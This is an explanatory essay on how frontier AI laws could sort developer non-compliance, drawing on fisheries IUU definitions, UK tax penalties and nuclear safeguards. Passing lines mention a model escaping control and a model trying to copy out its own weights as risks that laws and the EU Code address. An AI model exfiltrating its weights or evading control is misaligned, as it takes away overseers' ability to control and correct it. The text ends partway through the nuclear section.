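# Types of non-compliance with frontier AI rules and how each is enforced

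## The rules that AI developers can break, and three kinds of case

Frontier AI laws govern companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They require these companies to control the risk of large-scale harm and to tell authorities and the public how they do so. A company can fall short of what a regulator wants by hiding its conduct, by failing to report it, or by working where no such law applies. Fisheries law, tax law and nuclear safeguards distinguish these three cases and respond to each differently. The main AI statutes do not, and no regulator appears to have adopted such a scheme for AI, so for now the categories are analytical rather than legal.

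Three hypothetical companies show why the sorting matters. Each earns a billion dollars a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The three models have the same biology and hacking abilities and the same safeguards.

Arden, in California, edits its computing cluster's logs to show a total of 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the level at which state law applies. When the Attorney General's office asks, Arden replies that the law does not cover it.

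Brook, also in California, keeps accurate logs and publishes its safety plans. Every quarter it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of the model. The employee who prepares the summaries resigns, and nobody sends the next one.

Calder trains its model in a country with no AI law and sells it only there.

The public faces the same danger whichever of the three models a thief copies or a user persuades to help with a pathogen. Legally, though, the cases are very different. Arden has broken the law and lied about it, Brook has broken the law through an oversight that one email could fix, and Calder has not broken the law.

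### Compute, weights and the reach of a law

Whether a law covers a model depends largely on its training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate the figure in two ways. Working from the model's design, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter for each token as the model makes its prediction, and about four more as the training algorithm works out how to correct it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Working from the hardware, one multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they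 reach in practice, and by the running time. Twenty thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, give about 7 × 10^25. The two estimates rest on different records, so Arden's edited logs would also have to agree with its model design, its data and its chip invoices.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply. The model in the worked example is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use. The three states add any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer to the compute of the original training run. A model that starts at 9 × 10^25 can therefore cross their threshold months later, after another 2 × 10^25 of training.

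Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. In its findings for SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute in full). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a given developer, which is the weakness Arden exploits.

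Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model, and a stolen copy lacks the filters and monitoring that a company builds around its own service. The laws therefore treat the security of weights as a safety matter as well as a commercial one.

A law also needs a jurisdictional link to a company or model, such as a sale in its market or a place of business there. Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits that law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company is therefore not exempt just because its headquarters are elsewhere, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises. If Calder opened its service to customers in New York or Paris, it could immediately acquire legal duties, even if its model stayed the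 same.

### What is in force in December 2026

**European Union.** The AI Act places duties on providers, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Every provider must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff hosted by the evaluation organisation METR, explains that a company with a model of that size deployed in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

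The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed it, but Meta has not. Refusing to sign is not a breach, but a company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. According to Commission guidelines cited by Kodama and Chen, it may also receive more requests for information, which are the AI Office's formal demands for documents or answers.

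California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or begun a training run intended to use that much. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law addresses the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must arise from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from control.

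California's definition applies from the start of training, so it covers models that no customer has ever used. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that keeps a very large model in-house for research could therefore owe California a quarterly report on the risks but have no EU duties for that model.

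New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same two figures as California. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not bind anyone. The state has already opened its registration portal and tells large developers to register by the day the law takes effect. Kodama and Chen consider the law much like California's, but with faster incident reports and a more detailed safety framework.

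Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to adopt a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin on January 1, 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law-firm memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The compute and revenue tests again match California's. The memorandum also says that New York has a $100 million test for compute costs and a 100-person test for catastrophic risk, but the amended RAISE Act contains neither.

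**United States, federal.** Export controls on AI chips work differently from all of these rules. The Commerce Department requires a licence to ship certain advanced chips to certain destinations and users, so the controls can apply to a chip dealer who has never trained a model. They can also affect a company like Calder, whose training is lawful at home but whose hardware may have been sold illegally.

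### Managing the risk and reporting it

The duties in these laws fall into two groups. Substantive duties govern what a developer does with its model, and require it to assess the dangers, reduce them and keep the weights secure. Reporting duties require it to inform others by notifying an agency, publishing a document or answering a request. Brook broke only a reporting duty, and its safety work may be excellent. Another company might file every document on time but breach a substantive duty by leaving its weights on a badly protected server.

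All duties under New York's law begin on January 1, 2027. Those under Illinois's law begin the same day unless the table gives a later date.

| Duty | Kind | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement and follow a safety framework | Substantive | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Publish that framework | Reporting | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
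| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Reporting | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | Reporting | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Reporting | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| File a disclosure statement about the company | Reporting | None | Large developers | Large developers |
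| Commission and publish an independent audit | Reporting | None | None | Large developers, from 2028 |

Most of the duties in the table are reporting duties, and the substantive duty at the top is unusual because the developer writes the rule that it can later break. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must also comply with what it has written or face a fine. A company that promises to keep its weights safe from foreign intelligence services therefore takes on a much heavier legal duty than one that promises "appropriate" security, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write a vague framework. The obvious counterweights are publicity and, in New York, the requirement that the framework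 describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.

The European rules give developers less discretion. Signatories of the Code of Practice must at least protect their models against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy out its own weights. A poorly secured server could therefore breach a company's European commitments without violating California's rules.

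Reporting duties also differ in what they cover. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The New York text and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording. If thieves copy Brook's weights and nobody is harmed, Brook does not have to file an incident report for the theft alone in any of the three states. A signatory of the European Code would have to report it.

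Reporting duties matter for safety. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. An office of that size cannot watch every training run, so much of what it learns will come from the companies themselves. If a report is missing, the office can't tell whether it would have revealed a problem until someone investigates.

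### Did a rule apply, was the activity declared, and what did the actor know?

Three questions separate Arden, Brook and Calder, and the order matters.

The first question is whether a binding rule applied, because without one there is nothing to breach. The analysis of Calder's case ends here, because its training run is activity outside any regime, meaning activity that falls outside every binding AI rule because of who does it, where, at what scale or under which exemption. A Californian company that deliberately stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below the threshold also escapes the statute, but this is lawful avoidance, which complies with the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. A developer's state of mind can matter even at this stage, since California's definition depends partly on how much compute a developer *intends* to use. An internal plan for a run of 2 ×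 10^26 FLOP could bring a company under the law well before it has used that much compute.

If a rule did apply, the next question is whether the developer declared everything it had to. Unreported activity is activity that a binding rule required someone to declare and that they declared late, wrongly or not at all, whatever the reason. Brook's missing summary is an example. So is Arden's failure to produce a framework, a transparency report and risk summaries. Arden's doctored log is not itself a false filing, because SB 53 does not require developers to file a compute total. An open breach occurs when a company declares everything but still openly breaks a substantive duty. For instance, it might release a model without a test that its framework promised, because it reads the promise more narrowly than the state does.

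Arden and Brook differ in what they knew. Deliberate evasion means knowingly breaking a rule that applies, usually while hiding the facts from the regulator. Arden edited its logs, which is concealment, an active step to stop the regulator from learning the facts. Knowledge matters under only some provisions of the statutes. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It has no such exception for failing to provide a required document. The same maximum penalty applies to false statements, unreported incidents and departures from a company's own framework, and the amount depends on "the severity of the violation". A court might consider intent when judging severity, but the text does not mention it.

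Officials will often face these questions in the wrong order. To officials in Sacramento, Arden and Calder look much the same, since neither has filed anything or admits to being covered by the rules. To tell them apart, officials need evidence about compute and location from someone other than the company, such as a cloud provider, a chip seller or an employee willing to talk.

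## How fisheries law defines illegal, unreported and unregulated activity

In the 1990s, longline ships in the Southern Ocean were catching four times as much fish as the rules allowed. Some came from countries that belonged to the commission managing Antarctic fisheries, and they broke its rules. Others flew the flags of countries that had never joined and so were not bound by its treaty. According to *Bringing contextual reality to IUU fishing*, a 2025 interview study by Bartlett, Oyanedel and colleagues, the commission began using the term "illegal, unreported and unregulated" (IUU) fishing at its 1997 meeting.

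Most governments still use the definitions in the third paragraph of the *International Plan of Action* (2001), written by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). The plan is voluntary, but many later documents copy that paragraph word for word.

A ship's flag state is the country that registers it. A coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Beyond that are the high seas, where the flag state is mainly responsible for a ship's conduct. Countries that share a fish stock there often form a regional fisheries management organisation, which sets catch limits, closed seasons and reporting rules for its members.

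### Paragraph 3, clause by clause

A hypothetical ship, the *Marlow*, can break every clause in a single voyage. It flies the flag of Norland, a member of a regional tuna organisation, and starts out in the waters of neighbouring Sudmark.

Paragraph 3.1 defines illegal fishing in three parts. Clause 3.1.1 covers any ship that fishes in a state's waters without permission or against its laws. A clerk misreads the date on the *Marlow*'s licence, and the ship enters Sudmark's waters the day after the licence expires. Clause 3.1.2 covers ships that fly the flag of a regional organisation's member state and break the measures binding that state. The *Marlow* moves to the high seas and keeps fishing for tuna after the organisation has closed the season. Clause 3.1.3 covers other violations of national law or international obligations, including obligations accepted by "cooperating" states, which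 follow an organisation's rules without joining it. Norland requires an observer on every ship that fishes the high seas, and the *Marlow* has none.

Paragraph 3.2 defines two kinds of unreported fishing. The first, in 3.2.1, is failing to report a catch to the national authority, or misreporting it, in breach of national law. The *Marlow* did this when it caught 40 tonnes in Sudmark's waters and logged 30. The second, in 3.2.2, is failing to report or misreporting a catch from a regional organisation's area, in breach of that organisation's reporting procedures. The *Marlow* did this when it skipped the weekly catch report that the tuna organisation requires.

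Halfway through the voyage, the owner moves the ship's registration to Westhaven, which is not a member of the organisation. The crew keeps fishing in the same place through the same closed season, but the fishing is now classed as unregulated instead of illegal. It falls under clause 3.3.1, which covers ships without nationality, or with the flag of a non-member, that fish in an organisation's area in a way that is inconsistent with its measures.

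Under clause 3.3.2, fishing in areas or for stocks that have no conservation measures counts as unregulated if it is inconsistent with states' duties under international law to conserve marine life. The *Marlow* ends its voyage fishing a squid stock that no organisation manages, and Westhaven lets it continue until few squid are left.

If the ship had instead taken a few tonnes from a healthy squid stock, paragraph 3.4 could have applied. Under that paragraph, "certain unregulated fishing" may be consistent with international law and may need no response under the plan.

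None of the definitions mentions intent, so "illegal" in fisheries law covers much more than deliberate evasion. The clerk's mistake puts the *Marlow* in the same category as a vessel whose captain sneaks it across the boundary at night. The plan's paragraph on sanctions does not distinguish the two cases either. It says states should set penalties severe enough to deter IUU fishing and to deprive offenders of their profits.

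The categories also overlap. Both parts of the unreported definition require a contravention, so the false log entry is unreported under 3.2.1 and, because it breaks Sudmark's law, illegal under 3.1.1. One of the ten experts whom Bartlett and colleagues interviewed recognises only illegal and unregulated fishing and counts unreported catches as illegal. Keeping "unreported" separate is still useful in practice because scientists use catch data to judge how much fishing a stock can bear, and they may set the limit too high if part of the catch is missing. However, where no rule requires a report, fishing without filing one is not unreported in FAO's sense.

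"Unregulated" covers two very different situations. In 3.3.1, rules exist but do not bind the ship's flag state. In 3.3.2, there are no rules for the area or the stock. Going by the wording, the proviso in 3.4 matters mainly for 3.3.1, since 3.3.2 already requires conduct inconsistent with a state's international duties. Under 3.3.1, by contrast, a non-member's ship can disregard a regional closed season without breaking any obligation that its flag state has accepted. Readers can easily miss the proviso, since FAO's web page *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing* reproduces the three definitions but omits it.

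### Flags, ports, blacklists, certificates and cards

A flag state can act against its own ships wherever they are, so it is the obvious state to enforce rules against illegal and unreported fishing on the high seas. It can demand logbooks and satellite tracking, withdraw permits, or prosecute. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that flag states have a "responsibility to ensure" that their ships do not engage in illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing in the waters of the West African states that requested the opinion.

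Owners get around this by using flags of convenience, which means registering their ships in countries that accept foreign-owned ships and exercise little control over them. Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009) note in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* that these are mostly developing countries, while the ships' owners and operators are usually companies from developed ones. Some owners change flags repeatedly to escape conservation rules, a practice termed "flag hopping" in FAO's plan. Under the plan, states should refuse to register ships with a history of violations unless a new owner can show that the old one has no remaining interest in or control of the ship, or the state is satisfied that registration would not lead to IUU fishing. Each ship should also have an identification number that stays the same through every change of name and flag. The plan is voluntary,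 and a registry that earns fees from such ships has little reason to follow it.

Port states can act when a flag state will not, because the owner has to land the fish somewhere. Under the plan, port states should require ships to give notice before they arrive, with a copy of their fishing permit and details of their trip and catch. If there is "clear evidence" of IUU fishing, the port state should refuse to let the ship land its catch. If an inspection gives only reasonable grounds to suspect IUU fishing outside the port state's waters, the port state should report the ship to its flag state and may take further action with the flag state's consent.

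The plan suggests a tougher rule for ships from non-member countries that a regional organisation has identified as fishing in its area. Port states may presume that these ships have engaged in IUU fishing, and may refuse their catch unless the ships can show that it was taken in line with the organisation's measures. After its change of flag, the *Marlow* would have to show this to sell its tuna, and the port state would not need to show that the ship had broken a law binding on it.

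The Port State Measures Agreement of 2009 made port controls binding on the countries that join it. Lindley and Techera, in *Overcoming complexity in illegal, unregulated and unreported fishing*, call it the first binding treaty specifically about IUU fishing. It entered into force in June 2016 and allows authorities to stop a ship from docking or landing its catch on suspicion. It now has 84 parties, according to *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026). Ships can avoid inspection by moving fish to a refrigerated carrier at sea. Vessels suspected of illegal fishing are more likely to visit a strict port after meeting a carrier, which suggests that they have already offloaded the suspicious fish.

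A blacklisted ship stays listed when it changes flag. Regional organisations collect and share information on IUU vessels, and some pass their lists to the European Union. The plan asks states to keep fish from listed ships out of their markets and to warn bankers, insurers and suppliers about dealing with those ships. Members can therefore put pressure on an unregulated ship that they have no power to prosecute. But owners can change a ship's name or hide behind a chain of companies.

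Catch certificates track fish rather than ships. They are best suited to unreported catches, since an unrecorded catch should not get a valid certificate. The EU requires exporting countries to run a scheme that traces fish from vessel to market and confirms that the catch complied with conservation measures (Song, Scholtens and colleagues, *Collateral damage?*, 2020). Dishonest traders respond by forging papers or mixing illegal fish with legal fish.

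The EU also gives warning cards to whole countries. A yellow card is a formal warning that a government is doing too little about IUU fishing by its ships or in its waters. A country that fails to reform can receive a red card, and the EU then bans imports of fish caught by its ships. The cards are aimed at the weak flag states and coastal states that the other tools bypass. They are in some tension with FAO's plan, under which states should avoid unilateral trade measures. The United States has a milder scheme that requires US importers to provide catch data for 13 species and does not exclude countries.

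Denying a ship a market for its catch matters more because fines are a weak deterrent. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 study which found that fines would have to rise 24-fold to make IUU fishing unprofitable if authorities detected 20% of offences, and 74- to 173-fold at a more realistic detection rate of 5 to 10%.

### Ships that go dark

Inspectors often start with a ship's position, which they can get from two kinds of transponder. The automatic identification system (AIS) was designed to prevent collisions, and its broadcasts are public. Vessel monitoring systems report to fisheries authorities and are usually confidential. *Harnessing AI to map global fishing vessel activity* (Welch, Ames and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 98% of fishing vessels do not broadcast publicly, most of them small boats. Fewer than 1% of vessels under 12 metres carry AIS, compared with an estimated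 52 to 85% of those over 24 metres.

Satellite radar can detect a ship at night and through cloud. Analysts compare the detections with transponder data and call a ship "dark" if it has no matching signal. Le Billon and colleagues report that, on average, at least 28,800 fishing vessels longer than 15 metres were at sea at any moment between 2017 and 2021, and that only about a quarter were publicly visible through their electronic identification systems. They add that a missing signal does not by itself mean that a ship is fishing illegally.

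A ship may be missing from public tracking data for innocent reasons. It may never have carried a transponder, or no law may have required one. It may be reporting to its government over a confidential system, or its equipment may have failed. A captain who switches the transponder off may be hiding a good fishing spot from competitors. The satellite figures count ships that are missing from public tracking, which are far more numerous than ships whose crews switched off their transponders to evade the authorities.

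A gap in the signal becomes useful when it coincides with other evidence. Suppose the *Marlow*'s signal stops at the edge of Sudmark's waters, and an hour later radar detects a ship of the same length inside them. Sudmark then has some evidence of unlicensed fishing. To show that the captain meant to hide, it would need more, such as a record that someone switched off the transponder by hand, or the same gap on every earlier trip. Satellite radar alone will seldom provide that, because satellites pass over the same stretch of ocean too rarely to follow a ship that isn't transmitting for long, especially far from shore.

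### How large the hidden catch is, and what has reduced it

The best-known estimate of the illegal and unreported catch is 11 to 26 million tonnes a year. Agnew and colleagues based it on published reports and specialist studies of 54 countries' waters and 15 areas of the high seas. In each area they took the three or four species with the largest catches, 292 fisheries in all. They set a lower and an upper bound for each fishery from sources that used surveillance records, trade data, stock surveys and expert opinion. Where they had little data for a period, they adjusted the bounds for known changes in management.

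For 2000 to 2003 the bounds added up to 5.1 and 12.0 million tonnes a year. The fisheries in the study accounted for 46% of the world's reported marine catch, so the team scaled the totals up:

5.1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 11 million tonnes

12.0 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 26 million tonnes

This estimate assumes that the other 54% of the catch has the same rate of illegal and unreported fishing as the part studied. The study also leaves out fish thrown back into the sea and unregulated catches by small-scale fishers, so it does not measure all IUU fishing, although people often quote it as if it did. Song and colleagues, for example, give annual IUU landings as 26 million tonnes, which is the upper bound of this narrower estimate.

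Blaha's *Review of studies estimating levels of IUU fishing* reports that critics have objected to the wide range and to the raising factors, the multipliers used to scale the sample up to a world total. The choice of multiplier matters less than one might expect. Scaling up each ocean region by its own coverage, using the paper's regional figures, gives about 12 to 28 million tonnes. The quality of the regional data is a bigger worry. The Northwest Pacific accounts for more than a quarter of the total at both ends of the range, and the team had less confidence in its estimate there than elsewhere.

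The data are also more than twenty years old. A 2015 FAO workshop on global estimates proposed a review of existing studies and guidelines for making future ones compatible. Agnew co-wrote that review, *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized* (Macfadyen, Caillart and Agnew, 2016). FAO later developed a series on estimation methods, and *FAO IUU estimation methodology series*, a paper for the South Pacific's regional fisheries organisation (SPRFMO), sets out a proposal to test the methods on jumbo flying squid.

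Le Billon and colleagues give a newer figure of 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2019. This figure estimates illicit trade, using an assumed share of unreported catches. It measures something different from the older figure, so the drop of a third or more does not mean the problem has shrunk.

Evidence that enforcement works comes mostly from comparisons of catches before and after a change. Agnew and colleagues give three useful cases:

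- In the Barents Sea, illegal and unreported cod fell from 50% to 20% of the reported catch after countries in the Northeast Atlantic introduced joint port controls.
- In the Antarctic, IUU catches fell from 33,700 tonnes in 1996/97 to 3,600 tonnes in 2006/07, a drop of 89%, following action by the regional commission and individual states.
- In the Southeast Atlantic, illegal and unreported fishing fell from an estimated 25% of the reported catch in the late 1980s to 7% in 2000–2003. Coastal states had excluded foreign ships and taken control of their own waters.

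These are large falls, and the Barents Sea case is decent evidence for port controls in particular. But none of the three cases has a comparison group, so part of each fall may have come from changes in fish stocks or prices. The Antarctic series also starts close to the 1996 peak in illegal toothfish fishing, so some decline was likely anyway. All the catch figures are estimates.

The study also compared 54 countries and found that standard measures of governance, such as the rule of law and control of corruption, explained about 40% of the variation in illegal fishing, while the price of fish had no significant relationship with it. The link with governance is a correlation, and poverty may account for some of it, because poor countries may have both weak courts and few patrol boats. The results predate the EU's cards, since the paper describes the EU's import controls as a proposal.

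### The objection to a single label

Governments had doubts about the definitions before they adopted them. FAO's *Report of the Second Technical Consultation on Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing* (2001) records the European Community's view that the definition in paragraph 3 of the draft plan was "not entirely appropriate". The Community accepted the text so that the plan could go ahead, but said it would not recognise the definition as having force elsewhere. It added that a working group should have reconsidered the wording, had there been time. Canada shared the concern and placed a general reservation on the draft. The United States strongly supported adoption but admitted that the text was not ideal. Seven years later, the EU based its own import regulation on the combined category of "illegal, unreported and unregulated" fishing.

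The main complaint since then has been that the label makes small-scale fishers look like criminals. Song and colleagues point out that these fishers' boats are numerous and scattered, and that many governments have never asked them to report a catch. Some follow customary rules that are older than the state's fisheries law. Yet one study classified 80% of the world's non-industrial fishing between 1950 and 2015 as IUU because it found no record of the landings. An expert interviewed by Bartlett and colleagues said that a fisher with no means of reporting can lose access to the European market under the EU's import rules.

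Much of this comes from misreading the definitions. Under paragraph 3.2, a catch is unreported only if a rule required someone to report it. The same expert called paragraph 3.4 a rarely mentioned "escape clause" for small-scale fishers. A careful official could use both paragraphs to leave a village fishery alone, but importers and inspectors usually work with the label "IUU", which doesn't show which clause applies.

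Other writers want more criminal enforcement. Pauly (2017), in *Ask Dr. Pauly*, argues that illegal fishing is a crime and that police and courts should do more to stop it. Haenlein (2017), in *Below the Surface*, written for a British defence institute, presents IUU fishing as a security threat. That view makes more sense for industrial fleets, which Le Billon and colleagues estimate account for 82 to 93% of the illicit trade. However, *The International Fight Against IUU fishing* (2018), by CFFA, a group that campaigns for fair fishing agreements, argues that criminal justice is not enough for coastal communities, because corrupt ties between governments, political elites and businesses cause much of the harm.

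Small-scale fishing can also do serious harm, whatever it is called. Bartlett and colleagues cite an estimate that small-scale fishers in the Southwest Indian Ocean caught 2.48 million sharks in 2016, 73% more than reported. A government that exempted these fishers from all reporting would have no reliable way to protect the sharks. It could instead set up a simple reporting system and penalize only those who refuse to use it.

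Some of the experts in the study also defended the label. One said it has "brand recognition" and gets fisheries onto political agendas. Another doubted that anyone wanted a new round of international negotiations. The sample was small and included nobody from a government or a fishing company, so it is weak evidence of how widely practitioners hold these views. The study recommends using the combined term sparingly and specifying which of the three problems is meant. That would keep many lawful fishers from being associated with illegal fishing, but "illegal" would still cover both honest mistakes, such as misreading a date, and deliberate poaching.

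## How tax law and nuclear safeguards grade breaches

Unlike the fisheries definitions, UK tax law separates careless mistakes from deliberate cheating and sets very different penalties for them. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections used to check whether countries are keeping nuclear material out of weapons, focus less on motive and more on what a country has declared.

### The UK penalties for inaccurate returns

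HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, can charge a penalty when someone gives it an inaccurate document that leads to too little tax, an inflated loss or an inflated repayment. Under *Finance Act 2007, Schedule 24* (2007), the size of the penalty depends on how the inaccuracy came about and on whether the taxpayer owned up. *CH82510*, a page of HMRC's guidance for its own staff, gives the current ranges for domestic cases:

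| Behaviour | Meaning | Unprompted disclosure | Prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A mistake despite proper care | No penalty | No penalty |
| Careless | A failure to take reasonable care | 0–30% | 15–30% |
| Deliberate but not concealed | The taxpayer knew the document was wrong but did nothing to hide it | 20–70% | 35–70% |
| Deliberate and concealed | The taxpayer knew and also took steps to hide it | 30–100% | 50–100% |

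The percentages apply to the "potential lost revenue", which is normally the extra tax due once someone corrects the document. A taxpayer who discloses nothing pays the top rate.

Disclosure means telling HMRC about the inaccuracy, helping to work out the amount and opening the records. It is unprompted only if the taxpayer has no reason to believe that HMRC has found the problem or is about to. HMRC then scores the disclosure for quality, which covers its timing, nature and extent, and works out the rate:

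rate = maximum − (maximum − minimum) × quality

Suppose a company deducts £4 million of expenses that it never had and underpays corporation tax, at 25%, by £1 million. If a clerk entered an invoice twice and nobody checked, the company was careless. If the finance director knew the figure was false, the inaccuracy was deliberate, and if she also forged an invoice to support it, she concealed it. With a quality score of 80%, an unprompted disclosure of the forgery gives a rate of 100 − (100 − 30) × 0.8 = 44%. The other cases work the same way:

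| Behaviour | No disclosure | Prompted, 80% quality | Unprompted, 80% quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | £300,000 | £180,000 | £60,000 |
| Deliberate but not concealed | £700,000 | £420,000 | £300,000 |
| Deliberate and concealed | £1,000,000 | £600,000 | £440,000 |

The company owes the £1 million of tax on top of any penalty. Confessing early can affect the penalty as much as the degree of blame does. A company that deliberately cheated but confessed before HMRC suspected anything pays a £300,000 penalty, the same as a careless company that never came forward. This leniency can be justified because HMRC might have collected nothing without the confession.

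HMRC can also suspend a penalty for carelessness for up to two years, on conditions that would help the taxpayer avoid another careless mistake. If the taxpayer meets them, HMRC cancels the penalty. HMRC cannot suspend penalties for deliberate inaccuracies. If a mistake only delays the tax, the potential lost revenue is 5% of the delayed amount for each year of delay. Declaring £1 million of tax a year late through carelessness therefore carries a maximum penalty of £15,000.

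If a taxpayer later finds an innocent error and takes no reasonable steps to tell HMRC, the law treats the error as careless. *Correction of errors Draft Legislation*, a set of draft Finance Bill clauses, would treat an error as deliberate if the taxpayer failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. That would raise the maximum penalty in a domestic case from 30% to 70%.

### Proving intent in one case and estimating it across millions

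In an individual case, HMRC has to show that the taxpayer probably knew the document was wrong. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021, in a case on a related provision, that a deliberate inaccuracy requires an intention to mislead the tax authority, or perhaps recklessness. Officials infer intention from documents and conduct. HMRC's factsheet *Compliance checks for penalties of inaccuracies in returns or documents* gives the example of a false invoice for stock that the business never bought, which nobody would create through carelessness.

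Sometimes the law makes the taxpayer prove that it took care. Schedule 24 presumes carelessness when a tax avoidance scheme fails, and the taxpayer generally cannot rely on advice from the people who sold the scheme. It also presumes carelessness when a large multinational misstates profits on dealings between its own companies and has failed to keep or hand over the required records. The company can rebut the presumption, but it does not benefit from losing its records.

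HMRC penalises deliberate conduct fairly often. In 2021/22 it issued about 18,500 penalties for careless errors, more than 10,500 for deliberate ones and just over 1,000 for deliberate and concealed ones, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC issues penalties for inaccuracies*. These figures cover only the cases HMRC found and classified, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of behaviour is.

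The tax gap is the difference between the tax HMRC expects people to pay and what they actually pay. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) puts it at £59.2 billion, and attributes 35% of that to failure to take reasonable care, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the accountants' body ICAEW, puts evasion, criminal attacks and the hidden economy together at 26%. The two combined figures in the middle column below come from subtraction, and the right-hand column comes from HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025).

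| Behaviour | 2024–25 | 2023–24, as first published |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable care | 35% | 31% |
| Error despite reasonable care | 16% | 15% |
| Evasion | 12% | 14% |
| Criminal attacks (such as organised smuggling) and the hidden economy (income that HMRC never hears of) | 14% | 9% and 5% |
| Legal interpretation (disputes over what the law requires), non-payment and avoidance | 23% | 12%, 12% and 1% |

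On these figures, carelessness and honest error cost about twice as much as all the behaviour that ICAEW counts as criminal. Avoidance accounts for very little of the loss.

The split by behaviour is much less certain than the percentages suggest. For many direct taxes, HMRC checks a random sample of taxpayers and scales up the results. It then splits the total by behaviour using management information, assumptions and expert judgement, and it calls the result illustrative. The estimate for carelessness in 2023–24 rose from 31% to 35% within a year, judging by ICAEW's report of the revised figure. The total is uncertain too, and HMRC's *1. Tax gaps* (2026) rates the uncertainty as "high" or "very high" for components that make up 49% of it. Random checks are also less likely to catch well-hidden fraud than careless errors, so the evasion share could be too low.

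*Tax fraud gap 2021*, by TaxWatch, a British group that investigates tax avoidance, objects that some of HMRC's behaviour categories do not fit neatly into legal categories such as fraud. A dispute over "legal interpretation" might be an honest disagreement or a weak argument made in bad faith. TaxWatch also thinks that the professionals who design contrived avoidance schemes act dishonestly, which would make some avoidance fraud.

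AI developers can't be assumed to break rules for the same mix of reasons as taxpayers. Small businesses account for 62% of the UK tax gap and large ones for 12%. ICAEW reports that HMRC believes 55% of small companies may be submitting incorrect returns, and many of these companies presumably have no tax department. The companies that train frontier models have lawyers and compliance staff, so a missing filing is probably less likely to have an innocent explanation than one from a small business.

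### What a country has declared to nuclear inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what material it has and where, and the agency's inspectors check this declaration. They look for different things depending on whether the country declared the material and the site.

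Diversion means taking declared material out of its declared use, perhaps for a bomb. Inspectors look for it much as an auditor looks for missing stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

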